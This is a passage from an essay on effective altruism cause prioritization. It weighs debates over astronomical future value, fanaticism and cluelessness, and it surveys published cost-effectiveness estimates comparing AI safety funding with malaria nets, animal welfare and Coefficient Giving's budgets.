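That result depends on Grilo's choice to measure *v* in single lives. On the same curve, a world with a thousand people would also gain almost nothing, since *e*<sup>−1000</sup> is about 10<sup>-434</sup>. Yet preventing a deadly pandemic next year would very probably leave billions of survivors. If *v* were measured in units of 10<sup>52</sup> lives, the same formula would give about 0.35. Grilo says he has no firm view about the shape of the curve, but without this curve he has little reason to put the gain at nearly zero.

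The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objected with a simpler case, in which a new danger has a 1% chance of ending the universe at once and otherwise does nothing. The danger lowers the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it must restore that 1%, however large the future is. He also compared humanity's present situation to birth, which takes up about a millionth of a person's life, but during which better care can add decades to life expectancy.

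Grilo accepted the logic of the first case but thought that nobody could remove such a danger at a reasonable cost, because risks become harder to reduce when more is at stake. He asked for an example of an intervention whose measured benefits last more than a few centuries. Cotton-Barratt suggested saving species from extinction and said that people are bad at measuring long-term effects. Grilo doubted that a rescued species would permanently increase wellbeing. Similar doubts influence some formal models, including one by the research organization Rethink Priorities that counts no benefits from existential risk work after the year 3023.

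Cotton-Barratt's objection is the stronger one, since a person saved at birth may later die of something else but usually lives for many years first. Still, the analogy works only if humanity, like a newborn, can expect to survive for a long time once the danger has passed.

### How later risks shrink the future

Thorstad's main objection is that the people most worried about extinction have the least reason to expect a long future. His paper *High risk, low reward* starts from a model by Toby Ord in which each century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The value of the future is then *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, which makes the future worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

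Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*) × *r*. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*. Survivors get this century plus everything after it, which together are worth *v* ÷ *r*, so the cut is worth *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r* = *f* × *v*. The *r* cancels because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but also makes the future worth less. Even eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth only *v*, the value of one more century.

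A project's estimated value depends heavily on how many future lives are assumed. With 10<sup>16</sup> future people, a project that lowers the risk by one in a trillion is worth up to $40 million. If there are instead ten billion lives per century and a constant 20% risk, the same project saves 0.05 lives and is worth $200.

But extinction work can still be important in Thorstad's model. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain a tenth of a century's value, or a billion lives. Saving that many lives at $5,000 each would cost $5 trillion. Whether the work is more cost-effective than malaria nets would depend on how much such a cut costs, which is the kind of question GiveWell asks about other causes.

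Thorstad gives several ways to raise the value of cutting the risk, but most don't raise it much while the risk stays high. If centuries grow steadily better, so that the tenth from now is ten times as valuable as this one, cutting a 20% risk by 10% is worth half as much as the present century. If the tenth is a hundred times as valuable, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. With no growth in value, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

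The astronomical argument is most plausible if humanity is living through what Thorstad calls the time of perils, a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one, if the risk is 20% per century until the period ends.

| Risk per century afterward | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
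|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but Thorstad replies that a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it cared about everyone rather than only its own citizens. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, but it assumes that the danger comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction blame new technology.

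The same reasoning changes estimates for particular projects. Thorstad revised the biosecurity estimates of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would be alive at any time for a million years. Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes and counted only the reduction in risk during the present century. For comparison, he puts the cost of the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life saved.

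| Method of estimating the biological threat | Original cost per life-year | Thorstad's revised cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Second | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Third | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

If the total risk is 1% per century, the first method gives a cost of $50 or less, which is cheaper than global health work, while the other two give at least $1,800. The ranking depends on debatable inputs.

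Another of Thorstad's examples is a model by Christian Tarsney, in which people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares $1 million spent on human survival with $1 million spent on a health program that buys 10,000 years of healthy life today. The survival spending is better if the yearly risk of extinction is below 0.0135%. Thorstad assumes instead that settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on. At that same level of risk, the health program is then 500 times as good as the survival spending.

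The future may also hold fewer people than the planet could support. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. MacAskill once used a figure of 50 quadrillion people to illustrate the size of the future.

### Why small chances of safety matter so much

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that all these corrections are too small to matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach near-total safety, and a 10% chance that it would get there after surviving the present danger. Together, these make work to prevent extinction 100 times less valuable, but dividing a future of 10<sup>48</sup> expected people by 100 still leaves 10<sup>46</sup>. Assuming a 1% chance that people will fill space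 with as many happy minds as they can also lowers the total by a factor of only 100.

This reply identifies a weakness in models that use a single level of risk. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 1% chance that humanity soon becomes safe enough to last a billion years. At ten billion lives per century, the safe future contains 10<sup>17</sup> lives and the dangerous one about 50 billion. The average, weighted by probability, is about 10<sup>15</sup> lives, nearly all from the unlikely safe future. The two futures would contribute equally only if the chance of safety were about one in two million. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving a billion years either very high or very low.

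So Thorstad has to argue that lasting safety is extremely improbable, not just that nobody has made a good case for it. He also leaves aside the argument that matters most to people who work on AI, who often think that a powerful, well-designed AI system could end the dangerous period by managing other risks. *High risk, low reward* mentions this only in a footnote, as too complicated for one paper. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog pointed out that relying on it changes the argument. Donors are then asked not just to prevent a catastrophe, but to believe that a single technology could both cause one and then prevent all the others.

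### Acting on tiny probabilities

Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or have a 10<sup>-20</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>30</sup>. The second option has an expected value of ten billion lives, though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough benefit can make even the smallest chance worth taking. Thorstad cites Bradley Monton, Nicholas Smith and Richard Pettigrew for giving such chances much less weight, and Yoaav Isaacs and Hayden Wilkinson against it.

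Ignoring chances below some cutoff would stop most swamping, but it would create other problems. If each of a billion donors can lower the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, together they can lower it by ten percentage points. With a cutoff of one in a billion, none of them would help.

Defenders of fanaticism can also argue by small steps, as Yudkowsky did about torture and dust specks. A 99.9% chance of saving a billion people seems better than saving a million for certain, and it seems better again to multiply the probability by 0.999 and the number of people by a thousand. After about 46,000 such steps, the probability is down to 10<sup>-20</sup>. Anyone who would still choose the certain million over the final gamble has to either say which step was a mistake or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

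Another way to avoid this conclusion is to put an upper limit on how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of a hundred billion happy, free people at peace with one another. They say it is common sense that no better future would be worth a 99.9% risk of painless extinction if this society were guaranteed otherwise. But a limit on total value implies that what people should do today could depend on how well ancient or alien civilizations went, which seems absurd.

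Effective altruists who fear AI often say that their argument doesn't depend on fanaticism because they think the danger is large. Ord, for example, puts the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. That reply is fair for a government that could remove much of the risk. A person deciding where to give $5,000 still has only a very small chance of making any difference. But voters and campaign donors also accept small chances when the stakes are high.

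Bentham's Bulldog accepts fanaticism and goes further, arguing that work to prevent extinction has infinite expected value because there is some chance that future people could create infinite value. This gives the work something like lexical priority, since no finite benefit can compete and evidence matters only if it reduces that chance to exactly zero. But a reader who uses the name Arepo pointed out that if one option has some chance of an infinite result, so do all the others. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the calculation also can't rank a large reduction in risk above a small one. A donor would need another rule, such as choosing the option that makes an infinite result most likely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that likelihood for a malaria grant or an AI grant.

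### Whether the future would be good

If there is a 51% chance that the future is worth 10<sup>52</sup> happy lives and a 49% chance that it is equally bad, *V* is 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> lives, which still far exceeds the value of any near-term cause. If the two probabilities are swapped, *V* is equally large but negative, and the same reasoning makes preventing extinction the worst thing anyone could do. Factory farming shows that a richer society can create suffering on a huge scale without intending to.

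Some views about value make the danger more serious. MacAskill and Assadi consider the possibility that goodness has an upper limit while suffering doesn't. Humanity could reach about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If the happy society of a hundred billion comes close to the upper limit, any chance greater than one in 10<sup>22</sup> that somebody will devote all those systems to suffering makes survival bad in expectation. They offer this as a problem for the idea of a limit, and don't conclude that humanity should die out. Other views shrink *V* without changing its sign. For example, if failing to create a happy person harms nobody, the loss from extinction falls mostly on people already alive.

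An AI system that killed every human might build a civilization of its own. Grilo thinks suitable successors would very probably exist in that case, so much of the future's value would survive human extinction. MacAskill and Assadi observe that someone who cared only about the survival of a civilization descended from humanity would have no reason to work on AI alignment. But they count a world run by a misaligned AI as an existential catastrophe if that world has almost no value. Deciding how much priority to give AI safety therefore requires judging what such systems would do with the universe and whether their lives would be worth living.

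### Whether anyone can know the effects

Philosophers call the difficulty of judging an action's distant consequences "cluelessness". In the simplest form that Greaves and MacAskill discuss, a driver who stops for a pedestrian alters the timing of both their days, and eventually which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant or a great scientist, but the driver has no more reason to expect one than the other, so the possibilities cancel out. In harder cases, there are specific reasons to expect good consequences and specific reasons to expect bad ones, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

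Tracking asteroids is about as favorable a case as there is. People know how often the danger occurs and can count the asteroids they have found. Thorstad describes surveys that cost $70 million and have found about 95% of the nearby asteroids wider than one kilometer. An asteroid that size hits Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, and he supposes a one in a million chance that it would end humanity. For a future of 10<sup>13</sup> lives, he puts the cost at about $7 per life. These inputs actually give about $42,000 per life, even if every warning prevents a disaster, compared with $5,000 for malaria nets. The surveys match nets if the future holds about 84 trillion lives, and at 10<sup>16</sup> lives they cost $42 per life.

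Even so, it is less clear that the value of the future favors AI safety over other causes. Ord, who wants to reduce existential risk, thinks research into deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea, because people could also use the technology to steer one toward the Earth. Work on AI safety has a similar problem. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which can attract investment and leave less time to solve the remaining problems. Malaria grants have long-term effects too, since children who survive may change their countries' politics and economies. If a grant changes the value of the future by even one part in 10<sup>20</sup>, that change is worth 10<sup>32</sup> lives when *V* is 10<sup>52</sup>. The estimates for malaria grants and AI safety then both include the huge number, so it affects both sides of the comparison unless the donor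 has set aside a separate budget for each cause.

An AI safety grant could be a thousand times less effective than its supporters think and still keep its place in a ranking that depends on a number like 10<sup>52</sup>. It would lose that place if it slightly raised the risk of catastrophe, because *V* multiplies harms as much as benefits. Members who trust the calculation should therefore pay special attention to claims that their work makes AI more dangerous.

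## Attempts to compare AI risk work with other causes

A donor who distrusts every estimate of the distant future can count only people alive now. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on global health programs such as malaria nets saves 200,000 people. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so $1 billion spent on AI safety saves more people in expectation if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.0024 percentage points.

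Several effective altruists have published calculations like this one, so the movement does not treat existential risk as exempt from comparison. Their answers differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, mostly because they disagree about how much risk a dollar removes.

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, shows where the disagreement comes from. One member pointed out that $500 million, roughly what the largest funder had by then given to AI safety groups, would save 100,000 children through GiveWell's charities. Another suggested an 80% chance of AGI within present lifetimes, a 5% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe, a 10% chance that the catastrophe kills everyone, and that the funder's grants had solved 1% of the problem. On these estimates, the grants reduced the risk of everyone dying by 0.004 percentage points, equivalent to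 saving about 320,000 lives, or three times as many as GiveWell's charities would save. If the grants had solved only 0.1% of the problem, GiveWell's charities would save three times as many lives as the grants. People argue at length about the first three estimates, but how much of the problem the grants solved is no easier to estimate.

### Estimates restricted to people alive today

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, asked what work to prevent extinction is worth to someone who sees no value in creating happy people. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so in an extinction each would lose about 32.5 years, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis put the risk at 1% per century, spread evenly, and supposed that spending $1 billion a year would reduce that risk by a hundredth. Each year's spending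 would save about 247,000 years of life, at roughly $4,000 per year of life. When Lewis used ranges instead of single figures, the average cost rose to $9,200 per year of life.

That cost compares well with what rich countries pay for health care but badly with that of the best global health charities, which Thorstad puts at about $100. Lewis thought extinction work was a good buy on this view but probably not the best one, and added that finding it to be the best would be suspicious.

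Readers replied with very different figures. One had helped build a model at the Centre for Effective Altruism in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years lowered the risk by one percentage point, at a cost of £2 per year of healthy life. That reader now thought the true cost was at least ten to a hundred times higher. Another put the risk of AI killing everyone within 50 years at one in ten, assumed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk, and calculated a cost of $125 per life saved. Lewis's average is about $300,000 per life, 2,400 times as much.

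A later estimate on the Forum compared several causes. Its author had read a series of posts claiming that existential risk deserved priority even for people who did not care at all about future generations, and was suspicious that two such different moral views led to the same career advice.

| Cause | Main inputs | Cost per human life or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk to 8 billion people | $375 |
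| Animal welfare | Ten times as cost-effective as bed nets | $450 |
| Biological risk | A published estimate of about $104,000, lowered to allow for optimism | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people | $1,250 |
| Bed nets | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 |

AI ranks first only because of a guess about tractability, meaning how much of a problem extra money can solve. The guess came from 80,000 Hours, which had suggested some years earlier that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. The author assumed the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. It was also unclear whether 1% meant a hundredth of the risk or a whole percentage point. The author assumed a hundredth of the risk, but a whole percentage point would have made the cost $37.50. If the $3 billion removed only a twelfth of 1% of the risk, AI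 safety would tie with bed nets.

A commenter raised diminishing returns. The first $1 billion spent on existential risk may be very cost-effective, but the world will probably spend tens of billions over the coming decades, and a new donor's money comes at the end of that total, where returns could be 10 to 100 times lower. That would raise the AI estimate to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, from just below the cost of saving a life with bed nets to far above it. Because the estimates could be off by a factor of 10 or 100, the author regarded all the causes in the table as roughly equal and concluded that giving existential risk strong priority probably requires caring about future people.

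Another critic thought the exercise skipped too many hard questions, such as whether the estimate accounted for extinction ending all animal suffering and pleasure. The complaint is fair, because $450 of campaigning for animals equals a human life in the table, yet animals don't appear in the row for AI.

More recent attempts are broader. *Introducing Impact List* (2026) presents a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the good their donations do, using a cost per life for each of 28 causes. One reader noted that the default figure for AI existential risk, counting only the next hundred years, was $137 per life. Language models did most of the research behind the figures, and users can change any input. Another objection was that most people wouldn't understand a list that assumed AI was so dangerous. The site's creator replied that the disagreement was mostly about how the world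 works, and that the defaults should reflect the best available estimates rather than popular belief.

The result also depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) discusses a paper that values a life at $10 million, which would justify spending $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. A commenter replied that GiveWell's charities save lives for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times less. At that price, avoiding the same risk is worth $50 per person. The higher figure may suit a government deciding whether to protect its own citizens, but a donor who can send money anywhere has no reason to use it.

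### Rethink Priorities' models

In 2023, Rethink Priorities made the most thorough comparison of this kind. Its researchers asked whether existential risk work would still look good to someone who cared only about people living in the next 120 to 180 years. They imagined twelve projects costing $100 million each, and varied the chance that a project had any effect, the chance that the effect was good, the size of the harm if it wasn't, and how much risk a success removed. They measured risk in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In these units, the break-even point for nets in the opening example is 0.24 basis points per $1 billion.

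The most conservative project had a 20% chance of making any difference, and if it did make one, it had a 45% chance of making things worse. The most optimistic projects removed 5 to 10 percentage points of risk per $1 billion when they succeeded, a reduction the researchers considered implausible.

| Use of the money | Expected cut in risk per $1 billion | Years of healthy human life, or equivalent, per $1,000 |
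|---|---|---|
| Most conservative risk project | 0.2 basis points | 13 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight for hens | | 73 |
| Reliable risk project, modest effect | 1.6 basis points | 188 |
| Reliable risk project, larger effect | 7.2 basis points | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' weight for hens | | 1,132 |
| Less ammonia in shrimp farms, Rethink Priorities' weight for shrimp | | 1,471 |
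| Most optimistic risk project | 567 basis points | 67,125 |

With Rethink Priorities' weights for animals, nine of the twelve projects did less good than cage-free campaigns, and its researchers called the other three implausible. Those weights give a hen, if it is sentient, a capacity for welfare averaging 0.29 of a human's. With a range of 0.01 to 0.04 instead, ten of the twelve did more good than cage-free campaigns, though only five by more than a factor of ten. The choice between AI safety and hen welfare can therefore depend as much on assumptions about hens' capacity for welfare as on assumptions about AI. A longtermist could accept these results and still put existential risk first, because the model leaves out everyone born more than 180 years from now.

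The researchers then dropped the assumption that a donor should maximize expected value. Some donors dislike wasting their money, and dislike doing harm with it even more. Almost any single risk-reduction project will prevent nothing, so these donors would value such projects much less. Even a slight aversion of this kind made every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. Projects whose effects were 90% likely to be good still beat doing nothing under small to moderate aversion, but most of the plausible ones ended up within a factor of ten of the Against Malaria Foundation.

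The penalty was much smaller for donors who gave a project credit for changing the odds, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened. Under this version of risk aversion, the reliable projects kept most of their value, and a few plausible ones came out more than ten times as good as either nets or cage-free campaigns with the low weights. This version seems more sensible, because a fire brigade that makes fires less likely has done its job even in a year when nothing would have burned. A donor who demands an actual rescue cares partly about having been the rescuer. Both versions still penalize projects that might backfire, and that penalty is harder to dismiss.

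In May, Rethink Priorities (2026) announced a Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a model to divide donations among eight existing funds, including one for AI safety, one for biosecurity, three for animals and GiveWell's All Grants Fund. The model scores each fund by its expected effects in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. It then rescores each fund under several worldviews, which differ in how much weight they give to animals, the future and other considerations. It divides an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more money. Nine procedures are used to resolve conflicts between worldviews, including one that treats them as parties to a negotiation, and the final split is a weighted average of the nine results.

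The model also applies a discount for AI risk. If a worldview includes a 10% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, every fund that doesn't work on AI loses 10% of its score, because the catastrophe might undo its work. A belief that AI is dangerous therefore raises the estimated value of AI safety work and lowers that of everything else. The logic is sound, since saving a child from malaria achieves little if everyone dies five years later, but it makes the comparison depend even more on a single disputed probability.

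Rethink Priorities says it is "highly skeptical" that one cause deserves all the money, because that would require great confidence in particular moral and empirical judgments. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round distributed more than $700,000. That is a small sum for the movement, but the donors used a model to set how much should go to AI safety and how much to work on malaria or hens.

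Nick Laing, a Forum member, responded to the announcement by complaining that the research team leaned heavily toward animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that none of its members seemed to have a special interest in global health. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that no effective altruist organization was unbiased, including his own, and that this was why Rethink Priorities published its assumptions. He added that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and asked Laing to name an input he thought was wrong. Laing answered that hundreds of subjective choices could push a model in one direction without any single obvious mistake. This is a good point, and it applies to every estimate in this section. Neither of them suggested that it was improper to compare AI safety with malaria nets.

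### What a reduction in risk should cost

GiveWell's staff use a funding bar to judge when a program costs too much. A funder of extinction prevention could similarly set a maximum price for each basis point of risk removed. Removing one basis point would save, in expectation, 820,000 of the people now alive, so at $5,000 per life it is worth $4.1 billion.

A charity evaluator commissioned a set of thresholds along these lines. The most demanding is the price at which people who work on existential risk could eliminate all of it with the money available to them. If they had $10 billion and the risk were 20%, for example, they could afford $5 million per basis point. The author estimated this threshold at about $5.4 million. The least demanding is the most that humanity could usefully spend, modeled as a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and brings the risk from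 100% to zero. This threshold is about $3 billion per basis point, and the author would reject any project that cost more.

| Threshold | Price per basis point | Price per person now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to remove the whole risk with the money available | $5.4 million | $7 |
| Funding more AI safety researchers (median estimate) | $27 million | $33 |
| Target of a proposed existential risk fund | $100 million to $1 billion | $120 to $1,200 |
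| The most humanity could usefully spend | $3 billion | $3,700 |
| Break-even with malaria nets | $4.1 billion | $5,000 |

Even the loosest of these limits caps the cost of saving a life through AI safety slightly below what GiveWell pays to save one through malaria nets. A funder who enforced it could defend the spending without mentioning future generations.

The thresholds are so far apart partly because some reflect what a basis point is worth and others reflect what a funder should pay for one, given the alternatives. The author compared the problem to buying headphones. A good pair might be worth $6,000 to someone, but that person shouldn't pay $6,000 when a shop sells them for under $500. Similarly, a longtermist may think a basis point is worth trillions and should still refuse to pay $1 billion for one if another project offers it for $27 million. The author suspected that confusing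 the two had led people to overvalue longtermist projects. A funder can therefore accept a swamping calculation, in which the size of the future determines which cause comes first, and still compare prices within that cause.

To use such a limit, however, a funder has to estimate how much a project would reduce the risk. The estimate for funding AI safety researchers runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, a nearly 700-fold range. It starts from a guess at how much all AI safety work to date has reduced the risk and credits each new researcher with a share of that reduction. The author counted only the field's benefits, but wasn't sure that it had reduced the risk at all, since it may also have drawn investors' attention to AI. Another estimate, for a pilot scheme to produce food during a nuclear winter, was $260 million per basis point, with a 70% chance that the true figure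 lay between $2.2 million and $2.7 billion. Limits like these can rule out hopeless projects, but they can't do much to rank the rest.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, posted in September 2025, Trazzi (2025) asked the Forum for public estimates of what different AI safety charities achieve. An estimate might say, for example, that giving one group $10 million would lower the risk of extinction from AI by 0.01% to 0.1%, and ideally compare this with GiveWell's best charities. Michael Dickens, who makes rough estimates of this kind on commission, replied that AI safety had no equivalent of GiveWell. He wrote that nobody could match GiveWell's rigor, and that a rougher estimate would rely on invented inputs that readers would dispute and that would radically change the result. He still thought people should make more of these estimates. He first said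 that nobody had done so, then corrected himself when others pointed to models that Nuño Sempere had published in 2021.

Claire Zabel, who had moved from GiveWell to AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, said the field changes too fast for a cost-effectiveness estimate to stay useful. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. One study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, more than twice as long as ChatGPT had existed. Zabel also thought AI safety had fewer small donors who would act on such estimates. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, expected any single ranking to fail because people disagree about so much, but he saw some promise in separate estimates for each set of assumptions.

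Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform where donors fund charitable projects, gave reasons less related to uncertainty. He said that AI safety is a small field where people share opinions by word of mouth, and that publishing criticism of people one knows takes a thick skin. He added that the large funders would get their money whether or not they published their analyses, and that publishing would only expose them to criticism. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, does use cost-effectiveness estimates, according to a staff member, so some comparisons exist, but outsiders can't read them.

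*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* (2025) describes an attempt to fill the gap in about 20 hours. The author planned to evaluate donations to more than 50 organizations, and first sorted them by whether they try to make AI systems safer or to stop developers from releasing unsafe ones. Narrowing the list to nonprofits working on the safety of superintelligent systems left thirteen. Six of those were publicly asking for money, and the author was unsure how to rank them. Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding a seventh group and not these six would have helped, but it hadn't published them.

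Abramovitch and Chen (2025) wrote more bluntly in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that cost-effectiveness calculations are rare in AI safety, even though effective altruism began with them. They attributed this to supporters relying on vague arguments about the size of the future and concluding that whatever they do for AI safety is worth far more than other work. This is a lazy form of swamping, because supporters cite the size of the future instead of using it in a calculation.

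They began with videos because viewer data were easy to get. They calculated quality-adjusted viewer-minutes by multiplying the minutes people watched by three scores: how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message, and how much they themselves agreed with that message. A random viewer scored 1 for influence, while an audience of only the US president might score a billion. A video that urged people to build AI as fast as possible could get a negative score for its message. On this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar before any adjustment, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 8.

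One creator replied that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated the viewing time of his short videos by a factor of ten and had put his costs at $24,000 instead of $8,000. His corrected score was 389, up from 18. He also found that they had credited one podcast with its whole channel's 17 million views, when the podcast itself had about 1 million. These are large errors for a study of something as easy to count as video views, but the creator could find them because the spreadsheet was public, much as GiveWell found the hundredfold error in a figure it had relied on.

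Even a better spreadsheet wouldn't show whether watching a video makes extinction less likely. The unit is useful for ranking channels but not for comparing them with malaria nets. Chen and Abramovitch planned to extend the method to training programs, policy work and research. In April 2026, when asked what else Manifund had published, Chen mentioned only the study of videos and said nothing more was coming.

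### The value of one career

The best-known recent attempt to compare AI safety with global health is *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing between research and earning money to give away. The student used deliberately cautious inputs, assuming a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 5% reduction in that risk from each doubling of cumulative safety research. A 2029 graduate would have about 3.6 years before AGI arrived and would contribute 1.7 years of average-quality work to a field total of about 15,000 years. The student also assumed a 30% chance that nobody equally good would otherwise have done the job.

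The result was that one such career does as much good as giving GiveWell $5.1 million a year. Part of this figure comes from discounting GiveWell's work, because AI might kill the children GiveWell saves or might soon have saved them anyway. A larger part comes from counting about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only people alive today would lower the figure to roughly $460,000 a year, still more than almost any graduate could donate.

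Then a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group the student had cited for the 0.75%, pointed out that its actual estimate from 2022 was 25%. The student couldn't say where the lower number had come from, and suggested that an AI model used to gather sources might have been responsible. The error had weakened the case for AI safety by a factor of about 33. Readers couldn't have noticed it from the answer, because $5 million a year and $170 million a year are equally hard to check against experience.

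Readers thought the biggest omission was the chance that safety research does harm. One argued that much past research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development, and that nobody should start a career in the field without a theory of how to avoid repeating this. The student offered to add a 10% chance that the work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would reduce the estimate by a fifth. An earlier Rethink Priorities model was more pessimistic. Its defaults were a 96.4% chance that a small AI safety project has no effect and, if it does have one, a 30% chance that the effect is harmful.

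The student was least confident in the estimate of how extra research affects risk, and wrote that nobody had measured this effect. The 5% figure came from a range that a Forum commenter suggested. The 2018 estimates, Rethink Priorities' twelve projects and the funding thresholds all depend on similar guesses.

### Unwillingness or uncertainty

Such estimates may be scarce because people in AI safety don't want to compare it with other causes, or because the inputs are too uncertain for the results to be worth having.

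There is a strong case for treating these comparisons as uncertain. In a discussion of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, another estimate of how much risk such work removes, one reader suggested that GiveWell would recommend only AI safety groups if it wanted to save as many lives as possible. Another reader replied by citing a 2011 post by Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, on why donors shouldn't take such estimates literally. Karnofsky argued that the more error an estimate is likely to contain, the less it should change a donor's mind.

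Suppose a donor believes that about two-thirds of good projects are within a factor of three of malaria nets, and then reads an estimate that an AI project is 100 times as good as nets. If such estimates are usually right to within a factor of 1.4, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the donor's best guess should rise to about 70 times. If they are usually right only to within a factor of ten, it should rise to about 2.5 times. With errors as large as those in this section, an estimate might hardly affect the decision, and a sensible person could decide not to spend weeks making one. But a donor who initially expected causes to differ by factors of thousands would change their mind much more.

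Uncertainty is a reason to distrust a comparison between AI safety and bed nets, but it doesn't explain why people rarely compare one AI safety project with another, which Abramovitch and Chen also complained about. Those comparisons don't require anyone to know the size of the future or the probability of extinction. A funder could ask how many graduates of a training program went on to do useful research, and what each one cost. A refusal to trade away a sacred value doesn't explain this gap very well either, since people can usually compare ways of serving such a value. Chen's account of a close-knit field with a few large funders seems more convincing. The person who published the funding thresholds gave it some support by saying at the time that the effort no longer seemed worthwhile, given how funders behave.

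Sacralization could still have an effect if, as Yudkowsky warned, it makes people unwilling to refuse money to the cause. But some members evidently worry about cost. One asked on the Forum at what point spending on computing power for safety experiments stops counting as effective altruism, since $50,000 for a single experiment would save about ten lives elsewhere. One person replied that salaries cost far more than computing, and another said they would give such experiments very little money because AI companies already run many of them.

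Effective altruists rarely compare causes with each other, whether or not AI is one of them. Rethink Priorities calculated that only 2% of the movement's prioritization effort in 2025 went into comparing opportunities across causes. The rest went into choosing broad cause areas by rules of thumb or ranking options within them. If members were protecting AI safety in particular from comparison, they would probably compare malaria nets with cage-free campaigns much more often than they compare either with AI.

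Most of the published comparisons came from members of the movement, and several reached conclusions unfavorable to AI safety. Other members responded with corrections and rival estimates, which would be unlikely if comparing were generally taboo. But most of these comparisons came from students, independent researchers or small organizations, who controlled very little money. The largest funders have better information and far more at stake, but they have published much less about how they compare AI safety with other causes.

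## How the largest funder divides its money

Coefficient Giving was on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). How it splits that money between AI safety and malaria matters far more than the estimates that students and small organizations publish. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes its recent commitments to preventing catastrophes.

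| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

Coefficient Giving's support for GiveWell's recommendations has grown even faster. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for 2026, and on July 23, 2026, it raised that to $1 billion. For comparison, GiveWell raised $616 million from all its donors in its 2025 reporting year (GiveWell, 2026). On November 30, Coefficient Giving committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, 2026). It had not yet spent all the money it had committed for 2026. By that date, it had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants that year, worth $373.4 million.

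### Why it keeps separate budgets

Coefficient Giving divides its money among several worldviews so that no single one receives all of it, an approach it calls worldview diversification. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, which respectively prioritize measurable gains in human wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and including animals in moral concern. The human wellbeing budget covers malaria nets, and the catastrophe budget covers AI safety.

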